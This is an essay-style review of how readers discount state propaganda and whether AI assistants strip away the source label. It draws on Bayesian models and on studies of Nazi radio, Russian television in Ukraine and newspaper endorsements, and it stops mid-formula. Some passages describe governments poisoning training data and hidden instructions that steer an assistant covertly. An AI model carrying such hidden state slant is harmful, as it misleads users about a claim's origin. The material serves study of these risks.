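# Source discounting of state propaganda and the perceived neutrality of AI assistants

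## Source discounting and the claim that AI assistants escape it

Source discounting means believing a message less because of who sent it. Suppose a reader wants to know whether China is a democracy, and a Chinese state broadcaster's website tells her that the country's socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy". She may reason that an outlet directed by the government would publish that sentence whether or not it was true. Now suppose she asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the same words appear in the answer with no sign of where they came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote this wording, in translation, in *State media control influences large language models*. It came from a language model they had trained further on 64,000 news articles that followed a Chinese government script, not from a commercial product.

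According to the source-credibility limit, readers generally discount what governments and parties tell them, which limits what either can achieve by speaking in its own name. The worry about AI assistants is that they remove this limit. Waight and colleagues describe the process as laundering, in which a state's rhetoric goes into a model, loses its connection with the state, and comes out looking like objective information. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the same concern to general readers. Laundering is older than AI. For example, an intelligence service that plants an article in a foreign newspaper also hides the origin of its message.

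### Credibility, discounting and two neighbours

Source credibility is how expert and how honest an audience believes the sender of a message to be. Expertise doesn't require formal qualifications, and the textbook chapter *Credibility* counts an eyewitness to a car crash as an expert on that crash. Honesty concerns motive, meaning whether the sender would pass on what it knows. Audiences usually doubt the honesty of state sources more than their expertise. A sceptical reader can accept that a foreign ministry knows a great deal about its own border dispute but doubt that it would publish anything awkward. Because the audience judges both qualities, people may distrust an accurate broadcaster or find an inaccurate one credible because they like it.

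The classic way to isolate discounting is to keep a text the same and change the name on it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles, each with an author or periodical named at the end. One article was about whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The experimenters then quizzed the students on the facts and asked for their opinions separately, because discounting concerns only whether readers accept a conclusion, and a reader may learn every fact and still reject it.

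They repeated the questionnaire four weeks later to test for what psychologists call the sleeper effect. Earlier work had suggested that people who at first discount a suspect source may later remember the content but forget who supplied it, and so drift towards agreement. Whether or not the hypothesis holds, readers can discount a source only if they have it in mind when they judge the content. They might forget the source within a month, but an assistant that names no source never gives them that information.

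A distrusted source can also fail to persuade for reasons other than discounting, and people who say propaganda is "not working" tend to confuse these failures with discounting. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks it 40 per cent likely that a certain government has reduced poverty. This is her prior, what she believed before hearing the message. An unsigned article would move her to 60, but the same article under the state broadcaster's name moves her only to 45. The 15-point difference is the discount. If she instead closes the page as soon as she sees the logo, she stays at 40 because she has avoided the source and never read the argument. The logo might also make her suspect that the opposite is true, so that she drops to 30. This is backfire, in which a message moves its audience away from the position its author argues for.

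A total discount and plain avoidance both leave the reader at 40, so a survey that records only her final belief cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for assistants because an assistant could overcome avoidance without reducing discounting, by showing a state's claim to someone who would never open the state's website. Backfire would give a government more reason to hide its role, since doing so would prevent the loss of belief caused by speaking openly and also gain belief. How often backfire happens is disputed. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) defines it for corrections that strengthen the misconception they were meant to remove, and describes a debate over whether the effect exists.

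### What counts as a state source

State media are outlets that a government owns, funds or directs. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) places editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC at one end of this category and RT, the Russian state channel, at the other. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sorts outlets into seven types according to who pays for them, who owns them and appoints their boards, and who decides what they cover. The last of these, editorial control, is the hardest to establish. An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded when direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. *Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026) applies this classification to 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and finds that governments, ruling parties or interests tied to the state control 493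 of them, or 83.8 per cent.

Those 493 include 47 "captured private" outlets. No government formally owns them, but people linked to the state decide their coverage, and readers may not know this. The same difficulty arises with state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 articles from Chinese party and commercial newspapers that followed central government scripts, plus 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that openly teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Someone who reads a scripted article in a commercial daily sees no state label to react to, so part of what people fear from assistants has already happened in newspapers. Any claim that an assistant adds to a state's persuasive power therefore depends on whether readers would otherwise have seen the material under a state broadcaster's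 name or an ordinary newspaper's.

Partisan sources raise the same problem domestically. A party's website is easy to recognise, and a newspaper that endorses the party's candidate is usually recognisable too, at least to people who follow politics.

### How an assistant comes by its content

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the open web, and the model becomes more likely to produce wording that is common in that collection. The collection includes state text because governments publish a great deal of it for free. The developer then tunes the model on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes its tone, the subjects it declines to discuss and how it handles disputes. When someone uses the assistant,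 the model receives written instructions that the user usually can't see before it receives each question. The developer writes some of these instructions, and businesses that build their own products on the model can add more. Many assistants also search the web and give the model the pages they find along with the question, a step engineers call retrieval. The answer depends on all of these inputs, and its wording may not show which part came from which.

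A state or a company can intervene at any of these points. The most direct way is to control the developer. Waight and colleagues mention the concern that China regulates the company behind the DeepSeek model. They also mention an American case, in which Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. Hidden instructions require no retraining and take a minute to write. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to persuade each participant of the consensus view of academic economists, using the most effective arguments, tone and style, and forbade it to fabricate evidence. Anyone with access to the instructions could replace the economists' view with a government's.

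Governments can influence a model through its training text without access to its developer. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been a by-product of material that governments wrote to sway human readers, but others may already be writing for language models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data, reports that the pro-Russian Pravda network (not the newspaper of the same name) published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models. Propaganda can also reach an assistant through the pages it retrieves. In that case the assistant can link to the page, so a user who checks the link can once again see that a claim came from a state broadcaster.

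### Why an assistant might seem neutral

Perceived neutrality is the belief that a source favours no side, whether or not that is true. One proposed explanation for it is the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, quotes the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, who wrote in 2008 that if a machine chose a news story, the reader infers that the machine must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Sundar was writing about machines that select stories, so applying the idea to machines that write whole paragraphs about a government's record requires separate evidence.

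Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. Political questions often call for such judgements, so it is not obvious which belief a person will apply. *Machine heuristic* describes a mental shortcut, the assumption that machines perform better, and develops a questionnaire scale to measure it from three studies with 1,129 participants in total. That assumption seems closer to a belief in machines' expertise than in their honesty.

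Other features of assistants may give the same impression even to users who have no theory about machines. Their answers have no visible author whose nationality or party a reader could hold against the text. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, connects this with an older observation that people often find technical systems more objective than an identifiable human source. Style may also contribute. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points to the encyclopedic tone of the answers, their frequent references to "studies", and the habit of framing a reply as a summary of existing perspectives.

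Perceived neutrality is only one part of credibility. A user who thinks an assistant is unbiased may still discount its answers because she doubts its expertise. And a user who has never wondered whether her assistant is biased holds a weaker attitude than one who has considered the question and decided that it isn't. The two might give the same answer in a survey but react quite differently to a warning.

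### The argument in four premises

The case that assistants escape the source-credibility limit runs as follows.

1. People discount messages that they know to come from a state or a party.
2. People take AI assistants to be neutral.
3. An assistant's answers can contain a state's or a party's slant without showing it.
4. People therefore believe the slant more when they meet it in an assistant's answer than when they meet it at its original source.

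The fourth premise needs to be tested directly because the other three do not guarantee it, even though it looks like a conclusion drawn from them. The discount in the first premise might be small, or absent among people who trust their own government's media, in which case an assistant would have little to escape. The people who think assistants are neutral might not be the ones who distrust the state in question. An assistant may also weaken a government's claim by adding objections that the state broadcaster would have left out.

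For the first premise, field studies of broadcasts and newspaper endorsements follow real audiences but struggle to separate discounting from avoidance. Experiments like Hovland and Weiss's isolate the effect of the source label, but in an artificial setting. Surveys of citizens in authoritarian states are also relevant because they measure whether the home audience distrusts its own media. Evidence for the second premise comes mostly from surveys, though a person's general opinion of AI may not determine how they respond to a particular answer. For the third, researchers audit deployed assistants by asking them set questions, often in several languages, and rating the replies for slant. These audits do not measure whether readers believe the replies.

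The cleanest test of the fourth premise would randomly assign people to read the same slanted statement either under a state outlet's name or as an assistant's answer. Most experiments with AI make a related but different comparison. Some compare an AI's message with a human's, or vary whether people are told that they are dealing with an AI (identity disclosure). If the human is an anonymous writer or an expert, the result is weak evidence about a state broadcaster, which readers may trust far less. Other experiments tell people what the AI has been instructed to make them believe (intent disclosure), or warn them of a bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants before the conversation that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. If persuasion falls after such a warning, that is evidence that perceived neutrality had made the assistant more persuasive, and that people can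 discount an assistant with a known allegiance as they would any other source.

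## How a listener should weigh a source that may be biased

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, gives exactly how far a listener should discount a claim because of who made it. She compares how likely she was to hear the message if the claim is true with how likely she was to hear it if the claim is false. If she would have heard it in either case, her belief should not change. A listener who ignores a state broadcaster's praise of the state because it would air either way is applying this rule, even if she doesn't know it.

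### The discounting formula

A listener gives a claim the probability p before a source tells her it is true. She thinks the source may be honest and well informed, and so say "true" only when the claim is true, or it may be biased and say "true" whatever the facts are. Her trust, t, is the probability she gives to the source being honest and well informed.

If the claim is true, both kinds of source say "true", so she was certain to hear the message. If the claim is false, only a biased source says "true", and the probability of that is 1 − t. So the chance that the claim is true and she hears the message is p, and the chance that it is false and she hears the message is (1 − p)(1 − t). Once she has heard it, her belief should be p as a share of the total:

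belief after hearing "true" = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t))

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a more general model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which an unreliable source says "true" with a fixed probability, by default one half. Setting that probability to 1 gives the formula above. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) uses this source, which always says "true", as its example of a strategic sender.

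If a listener starts undecided, with p = 0.5, and her trust in the source is 0.2, she should end at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.56. If her trust is 0.9, she should end at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.91. The worry about AI assistants is that when one repeats a state's claim that warrants a trust of 0.2, she will give it 0.9 because she thinks assistants are neutral. She would then end at 0.91 instead of 0.56.

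A careful listener can make this mistake too. If nine in ten assistants really are honest about the subject, a user who can't tell them apart is right to put the chance that hers is honest at 0.9, and 91 per cent of the claims that users hear endorsed will be true. But all of the false endorsements go to users of the tenth assistant. It tells them every time that the claim is true, and they believe it with 0.91 confidence, although it is true only half the time. A biased assistant can therefore be trusted because most other assistants are honest.

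### Trust changes as well

So far the listener has revised her belief in the claim but not her trust in the source. An unlikely claim should make her revise both. Suppose she gives the claim a 0.1 probability of being true and the source a 0.5 probability of being honest, and imagine 1,000 such cases. The claim is true in 100 of them, and she hears "true" in all 100, including 50 where the source is honest. It is false in the other 900, and she hears "true" in the 450 where the source is biased. Of the 550 "true" messages, 100 are correct and 50 come from an honest source. Her belief in the claim should rise from 0.1 to 0.18 (100/550), and her trust in the source should fall from 0.5 to 0.09 (50/550).

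A researcher would conclude that the message had persuaded this listener a little if the question was about the claim, but that it had ruined the broadcaster's reputation if the question was about the broadcaster. In *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?*, Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev model both changes, with citizens who are unsure about the state outlet's credibility and about the policy it defends.

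How much trust the source loses depends on how surprising the claim was. If the listener had given the claim a probability of 0.9, her trust would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.47. Noor and Yang state the general rule that trust rises only if the message was more likely to come from a truthful source than from a biased one. In the simple model, a "true" never meets that condition, but a "false" always does, because a biased source would not have said it. A single admission against the source's interest should therefore restore trust completely. That inference is much weaker for an AI assistant, whose slant can differ by subject. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) gives the example of a model that leans right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. A user who has seen an assistant criticise a government's economic record has learned little about how the assistant will describe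 that government's border dispute.

People seem to reason at least roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how a message's content and its source's reliability affect each other in people's judgements. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in how participants revised their trust in a source that had backed an unlikely hypothesis.

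People are likely to go wrong when a source repeats itself. Hearing the same source say "true" three times should count no more than hearing it once, since biased and honest sources would both repeat themselves. But a listener might treat each repetition as a new report and update from the belief she held after the last one. With p = 0.5 and t = 0.2, her belief would then rise to 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60, even as she trusted the source less each time. Someone who gets the same slanted answer in three separate conversations with an assistant could easily make this mistake.

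A listener who has no record of a source's past accuracy has to judge the source by her own beliefs while also using the source to test those beliefs. Merdes and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, and argue from simulations that neither of the two leading models solves it. To find out whether an assistant is biased, a user needs something to check its answers against, because thinking hard about them isn't enough.

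### When a message should backfire

The formula never produces backfire on the claim itself. Hearing "true" multiplies the listener's odds on the claim by 1 / (1 − t), which is 10 at a trust of 0.9, 1.25 at a trust of 0.2, and 1 at a trust of zero, which leaves her belief unchanged. Allowing the honest source to make mistakes, as Noor and Yang do, changes the size of the effect but not its direction, as long as an honest source says "true" more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

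A listener should lower her belief in a claim only if the source is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. For example, a finance ministry that sees little need to reassure anyone in good times might announce that the banks are sound in 60 per cent of the weeks when they are, and in 90 per cent of the weeks when they aren't. A customer who gave the banks a 0.5 chance of being sound should lower that to 0.4 when she hears the announcement. The chance that the banks are sound and the ministry says so is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, the chance that they are unsound and it still says so is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and 0.30 is 40 per cent of the sum.

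*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reaches a similar result, which it calls anti-updating, by another route. Its agent averages the belief she would hold if the reported evidence were real and the belief she would hold if it were not, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and would move to 0.7 if the evidence were real and to 0.3 if it were not. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is real, she ends at 0.4, so she has treated the report as a sign that the evidence points the other way.

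Propaganda can also backfire by lowering a listener's opinion of the government more than her belief in the claim. Suppose a decent government would commission a fawning tribute to its leader with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.6. If a citizen initially thinks her government is equally likely to be decent or bad, seeing the tribute should lower her probability that it is decent from 0.5 to 0.33, whether or not she believes the content. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, suggest a similar mechanism where Nazi broadcasts were counterproductive. The discounting formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the source's honesty is unrelated to whether the claim is true. That assumption is reasonable for a claim about vaccines, but much less so when a government's own channel praises the government.

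Propaganda seems less likely to backfire by either route when it comes through an assistant. The customer learned something from the ministry's decision to speak, whereas an assistant usually answers because the user asked. And users won't think worse of a government for propaganda if they don't know the government wrote it. If an assistant raised a political subject unprompted, however, users might learn something from its decision to do so.

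### Governments that need an audience

So far the source's bias has been fixed. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008) lets the government choose the bias and examines why it would ever stop short of constant lying. In the model, citizens decide whether to take an action, such as joining a state-sponsored rally, that leaves them better off only if conditions are good. The government wants them to act either way. Its channel always reports good news when conditions are good, and when they are bad it reports good news with probability b, the bias the government chooses. A citizen who hears good news then believes that conditions are good with probability p / (p + (1 − p)b), which is the discounting formula with b in place of 1 − t.

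Citizens in this model know the bias, and watching takes time they could spend on something else. If the channel always reports good news, they learn nothing from it and don't watch, so the government can't influence them. Suppose, for illustration, that the action costs 1 and returns 3 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise, that the prior probability of good conditions is 0.3, and that the cost of watching varies evenly across citizens from 0 to 2.5. An honest channel attracts 24 per cent of citizens, and on average 7.2 per cent of all citizens act. The government gets the most citizens to act with a bias of 0.21. Its audience shrinks to 18 per cent, but viewers hear good news more often and still give it a 0.67 probability of being true, so 8.1 per cent of all citizens act. With any more bias, the loss of viewers would outweigh the effect of more frequent good news.

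Advertising strengthens this restraint, since a channel that loses viewers also loses revenue. But it also gives the government a reason to seize private channels, because it would otherwise have to compensate their owners for the advertising revenue they lose by slanting the news.

Gehlbach and Sonin assume that citizens can observe the editorial policy, and defend this for broadcasting, where viewers can easily tell one presenter's programme from another's. The assumption fails for an assistant that runs on hidden instructions. Suppose the government in the example secretly raised the bias to 1 while viewers still believed it was 0.21. The same 18 per cent would watch, but all of them would hear good news and act, so more than twice as many people would act as before. This would work only while users doubted that a government was involved, because people who knew that a government ran the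 service would expect it to cheat and would stop listening.

Assistants also weaken the restraint on bias even when the bias is not hidden. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to write code or plan meals loses little if its answers about a foreign government are slanted, so she has no strong reason to stop using it even after she notices.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

Much state propaganda is far cruder than a government worried about its audience would produce. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* adds censorship and repression to a model of this general type and finds that propaganda then carries no information. It would therefore need some other purpose, and in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposes that it demonstrates the government's strength.

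Bayes' rule also applies to what a citizen can infer from propaganda about the regime's strength. Suppose the probability that a regime could fill every channel with its slogans is 0.9 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A citizen who sees the slogans everywhere should raise her probability that the regime is strong from 0.5 to 0.75, even if she believes none of them. Huang's example in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) is Xinwen Lianbo, the Chinese state news programme that the government airs nationwide at seven every evening even though viewers often ridicule it. Viewers may also infer that everyone else has noticed the state's power, which makes protest look lonelier and more dangerous.

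Huang distinguishes this "hard" propaganda from "soft" propaganda, such as a credible-looking news story, which can persuade in the ordinary way. He expects hard propaganda to lower both people's opinion of the regime and their willingness to protest, and his survey experiment in China supported both predictions. In his earlier evidence, Chinese students who remembered more of their compulsory political lessons were no happier with the system of government but thought it stronger. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) finds the link between memory and perceived strength unclear, since able students may simply judge the government's strength more accurately. In an apparent reply in the comments, Huang points out that the analysis controlled for academic standing.

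If the main purpose of state propaganda is to signal power, its limited credibility matters less than it seems. People can discount a government's claims and still see it as powerful, as long as they know the claims come from the government.

### Motivated reasoning and persuasion knowledge

Motivated reasoning, an idea from psychology, explains resistance to a message without assuming that listeners calculate well. It means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favours. A person reading an unwelcome message searches for objections, and may find enough to end up further from its position than she began. Huang draws on this research to explain why crude propaganda might backfire. If this account is right, resistance depends mainly on how well the message fits the reader's views, so removing a state's name from a text should increase its persuasiveness most among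 readers who had no strong objection to its content.

It is difficult to tell motivated reasoning from ordinary distrust. If two people disagree more after reading the same article, each may be protecting a favoured conclusion. But Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show with a Bayesian model that this can also happen because people began with different views of the source's reliability, even when their opinions on the issue don't affect how they process the evidence. An experiment that measures only final opinions can't distinguish between these explanations. Attributing the same text to different sources would help, since someone who is only protecting a conclusion should object to the text whatever its source.

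Persuasion knowledge is people's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and of how such attempts work. It matters in advertising because readers become more guarded when they realise that an article is an advertisement. The intention to persuade triggers this awareness, whether or not the source is honest. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking is obviously trying to persuade her, and is telling the truth. A Bayesian patient who trusts her doctor would not discount the advice, though a patient who resents being pushed might.

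A chatbot gives users few of the usual signs that a source intends to persuade them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* summarises 2025 research that found people see chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading than human sources, and therefore resist less when a chatbot presents opposing views. If that is right, an assistant could reduce both the resistance to opposing views that motivated reasoning predicts and people's tendency to discount claims from a source they distrust.

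### Predictions for unknown, suspected and announced bias

For an assistant that favours a government, these theories give different predictions depending on what its users know. The Bayesian row assumes that a user starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and hears the assistant assert it without support. The user's trust in the assistant is 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in the three cases.

| Account | Bias unknown | Bias suspected, direction unclear | Bias announced |
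|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian discounting | Belief rises to 0.91 | Belief rises to 0.75 | Belief stays at 0.50 |
| Audience limits (Gehlbach and Sonin) | The provider can slant heavily without losing users | Some users who want reliable news leave | The provider moderates the slant to keep its users |
| Signalling (Huang) | The government looks no stronger | Little effect | The government looks stronger, even to users who believe nothing |
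| Motivated reasoning | Users resist unwelcome answers and accept welcome ones | Opponents gain an excuse to dismiss the answers | Opponents resist more and supporters hardly react |
| Persuasion knowledge | Little resistance | Some resistance, including to honest answers | The most resistance |

The 0.75 applies to a user who doesn't know which way the source is biased. She splits her suspicion equally between a source that always says "true" and one that always says "false", so she expects to hear "true" with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. If she knew that any bias ran towards "true", her belief in the claim would be only 0.67 at the same trust of 0.5. Naming the direction of a bias should therefore increase discounting even when it doesn't change how likely she thinks the bias is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political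 persuasion* (2026) used both types of warning. One stated that language models can be prompted to manipulate people, and the other also named the side this AI had been told to argue for.

A bare assertion from a source with an announced bias is worth nothing as evidence, but assistants usually also give reasons. A user can check whether an argument is valid or a statistic is real without trusting the assistant. She should still ask what it has left out, since a biased source can select only the true facts that help its case. If people who know exactly which view an assistant is promoting still change their minds, its arguments have probably persuaded them, and its apparent neutrality can't fully explain its influence.

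A warning can also do harm if the assistant's answers are sound. The theory of persuasion knowledge predicts that users will resist even a correct answer once they learn that it is meant to persuade them. They may also become suspicious of other assistants. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue for the consensus view of economists and found that their warnings made it seem less persuasive and slightly lowered general trust in AI chatbots.

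For a government, the signalling row conflicts with the others. An assistant that hides its allegiance might persuade people who would discount a state broadcaster, but it does nothing to display the state's power. If every citizen knows the assistant is the government's, it could intimidate people but convince hardly anyone. A government that wants both to persuade and to intimidate would need to keep its broadcasters alongside the assistant.

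## Broadcasts, newspaper endorsements and voters

People who listen to a government station often supported the government already, so comparing them with everyone else reveals little about how the station affected their opinions. Researchers who study propaganda outside the laboratory therefore tend to compare election results in towns that a broadcast reached with results in towns it missed, because the reasons it reached some towns and not others have little to do with politics.

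### Comparing places with and without a signal

The strength of a radio or television signal in a town depends on the transmitter's power, its distance and any hills in between. Researchers predict signal strength with a standard engineering program, the Irregular Terrain Model. Suppose two towns have similar incomes and voting histories, but a ridge blocks the signal to one. If they start to vote differently once the station begins campaigning, the station is the likely cause, provided the ridge doesn't affect votes in some other way.

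Researchers spend most of their effort defending that proviso. Broadcasters put transmitters near cities, and city people may vote differently from country people with or without a radio. This was a particular difficulty for Adena and colleagues, who studied German radio from 1928 onwards. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to separate the places that could listen from those that couldn't, so they also had to use distance from the transmitter. They therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city and the results of the 1924 election, held before the general public had radio. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when German radio carried no politics, and found no sign that a stronger signal went with more or fewer Nazi votes.

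These comparisons measure the effect of being able to listen, which is smaller than the effect of listening. To estimate the effect of listening, researchers calculate a persuasion rate, the share of the audience that changes its behaviour because of the broadcast. If a signal turns 30 of every 100 voters into listeners, and 3 of the 100 vote differently as a result, the rate is about 10 per cent. It is somewhat higher if the calculation excludes listeners who would have voted that way anyway.

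### Official broadcasts that moved votes

The political content of German radio changed twice between 1929 and 1933. A 1926 regulation had banned such content. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against reparations payments, and the democratic Weimar government responded by broadcasting political news and speeches in its own favour. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Nazi officials made 4 radio appearances between 1923 and Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 28 in the five weeks before the election that March. Hitler, who had never had access to the radio before, spoke 16 times in those weeks.

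Adena and colleagues estimate how the Nazis would have done if nobody had subscribed to radio. In September 1930, when broadcasts were against them, the Nazis won 18.2 per cent of the vote, and without radio they would have won 22.3 per cent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi radio, they won 43.9 per cent, and without radio they would have won 41.0 per cent. That difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. New transmitters can't explain why the effect changed direction, because radio still hurt the Nazis in 1930 and helped them in 1933 when the researchers used a single year's map of signal strength for both elections.

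On both occasions the government of the day was campaigning for itself. Listeners heard ministers, and later Hitler himself, so they can have had little doubt about who was speaking. A strong version of the source-credibility limit would predict little effect from either campaign, but Adena and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 36.8 per cent in 1930 and 9.8 per cent in 1933. For comparison, they cite rates of 12 per cent for the American channel Fox News and 65 per cent for an independent Russian channel that urged viewers to vote against the government's party in 1999.

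The almost fourfold difference between the two rates does not measure how much more Germans trusted the republic's ministers than the Nazis. The 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Persuading people not to vote for a party is also easier than persuading them to vote for it, because anyone who stays at home counts as a success. Both rates were also calculated by assuming that four voters listened for every paid subscription, but nobody recorded the actual number.

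Ukrainian voters had even more reason to be suspicious of Russian television in 2014, when they voted in presidential and parliamentary elections after Russia had annexed Crimea and while a Russian-backed separatist conflict was developing in the east. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compare Ukrainian settlements that received a clear Russian analogue television signal from across the border with neighbouring settlements that received none. They estimate that Russian television still substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Their survey of individual voters indicates that it did this by changing attitudes, and not merely by getting sympathisers to the polls.

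So an openly partisan state source can persuade people, even during a conflict with the country it broadcasts to. Any extra influence a government gains from an AI assistant has to be measured against what it already achieves under its own name, which was considerable in these two cases.

### One broadcast, different audiences

These averages combine audiences that responded very differently. Elections held under the Nazi dictatorship are poor evidence of public opinion, so for the later 1930s Adena and colleagues measured acts that depended on ordinary people. One measure was the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by local non-Jews. Another was the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. Across all cities, a radio signal one standard deviation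 stronger led to 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters.

They then divided the cities by how antisemitic their populations had been before the broadcasts. No opinion polls measured this, so they used the pogroms of 1349, when townspeople in many German cities attacked Jews during the Black Death. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had earlier traced antisemitic violence in Nazi Germany to these medieval attacks. A city without Jews could not have had a pogrom, so the comparison covers only the 300 or so cities that had a Jewish community at the time.

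In the cities that had not attacked their Jewish residents in 1349, the same increase in signal strength led to 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. In the cities with a pogrom, the published estimates imply that both rose by roughly 15 per cent.

Adena and colleagues take the decreases as evidence of dissuasion, meaning that the broadcasts turned some listeners against their message. Propaganda can increase persecution without changing anyone's mind, by showing people who already hate a group that the state won't punish them for acting on it. But this signal can't make people denounce their neighbours less. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

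The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The fall in deportations is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The fall in letters is much clearer statistically, but the average German city produced fewer than two letters in four years. When the researchers also measured predisposition by votes for a far-right party in 1924, radio typically had no effect on antisemitic acts in the least receptive quarter of places, rather than reducing them. They reply, fairly, that a low vote for one party doesn't show that a city was free of antisemitism, but the backfire result then depends mainly on a measure based on events six centuries earlier. Deportations might also have fallen because Jewish residents who heard the broadcasts emigrated sooner, though that wouldn't explain the fall in letters.

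Evidence from Ukraine shows a similar split among voters whose past choices are on record. Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Russian television had its largest effect on people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. It had less effect on strongly pro-Western voters and drove some of them further away. The average effect of a channel therefore depends on who lives within range. If a channel raised the pro-Russian vote by 6 points among sympathisers and lowered it by 2 points among opponents, that vote would rise by 3.6 points in a district with 70 per cent sympathisers and 30 per cent opponents. It would fall by 0.4 points in a district with 20 per cent sympathisers and 80 per cent opponents. The area that Peisakhin and Rozenas studied had long favoured pro-Russian candidates, which helps to explain why Russian television raised the pro-Russian vote there overall.

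People who vote for pro-Russian candidates may well trust Russian television. If so, many of the viewers it persuaded never discounted it much, and they would have little reason to trust an AI assistant more.

A broadcast can also provoke people outside its intended audience. Serbian public radio has an official mission to strengthen Serbian national identity, and villagers across the border in Croatia can understand it. Croatia fought a war with Serb forces from 1991 to 1995. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, visited 139 of these villages with a portable radio and could pick up the stations in 16. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.6 percentage points more in villages with reception, against an average vote share of about 7 per cent. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common there, by at least 35 percentage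 points. Many Croats seem to have tuned in for Serbian pop music and heard the political content as well. Only 26 per cent of the people interviewed in villages with reception said they never listened.

This result is less secure than it looks from the headline figure. DellaVigna and colleagues found no effect in the same villages in the 2003 election, for which their data were poorer. When they controlled for the signal each village would have received without obstacles, their hand-collected measure of reception no longer predicted the nationalist vote, though their calculated measure of signal strength still did. One check supports the result: Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference to the nationalist vote, so good reception in general doesn't seem to explain it.

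The Croatian case is backfire only in a loose sense, because the station wasn't trying to persuade Croats. It also suggests that attributing a broadcast to a state can strengthen its effect on listeners hostile to that state. A Croat who hears Serbia's public broadcaster take a hostile line on Croatia learns something about Serbia, and she would learn much less from the same words without a source. An AI assistant that repeated the station's account of the war might therefore anger her less, whether or not she believed it.

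### Endorsements that readers did not expect

Newspaper endorsements come closer to holding the message fixed. Both the *New York Times* and the *Denver Post* endorsed Al Gore for president in 2000, but readers had far more reason to expect it from the *Times*. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) combined interviews with 32,014 people before the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections with the dates of their newspapers' endorsements. They could then compare people interviewed after their paper's endorsement with similar readers interviewed before it.

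In their model, a newspaper learns something about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the evidence passes a certain threshold. A left-leaning paper sets a low threshold, so its endorsement of a Democrat tells readers only that the evidence wasn't terrible. The model measures how informative an endorsement is as follows:

credibility = φ(z) / P

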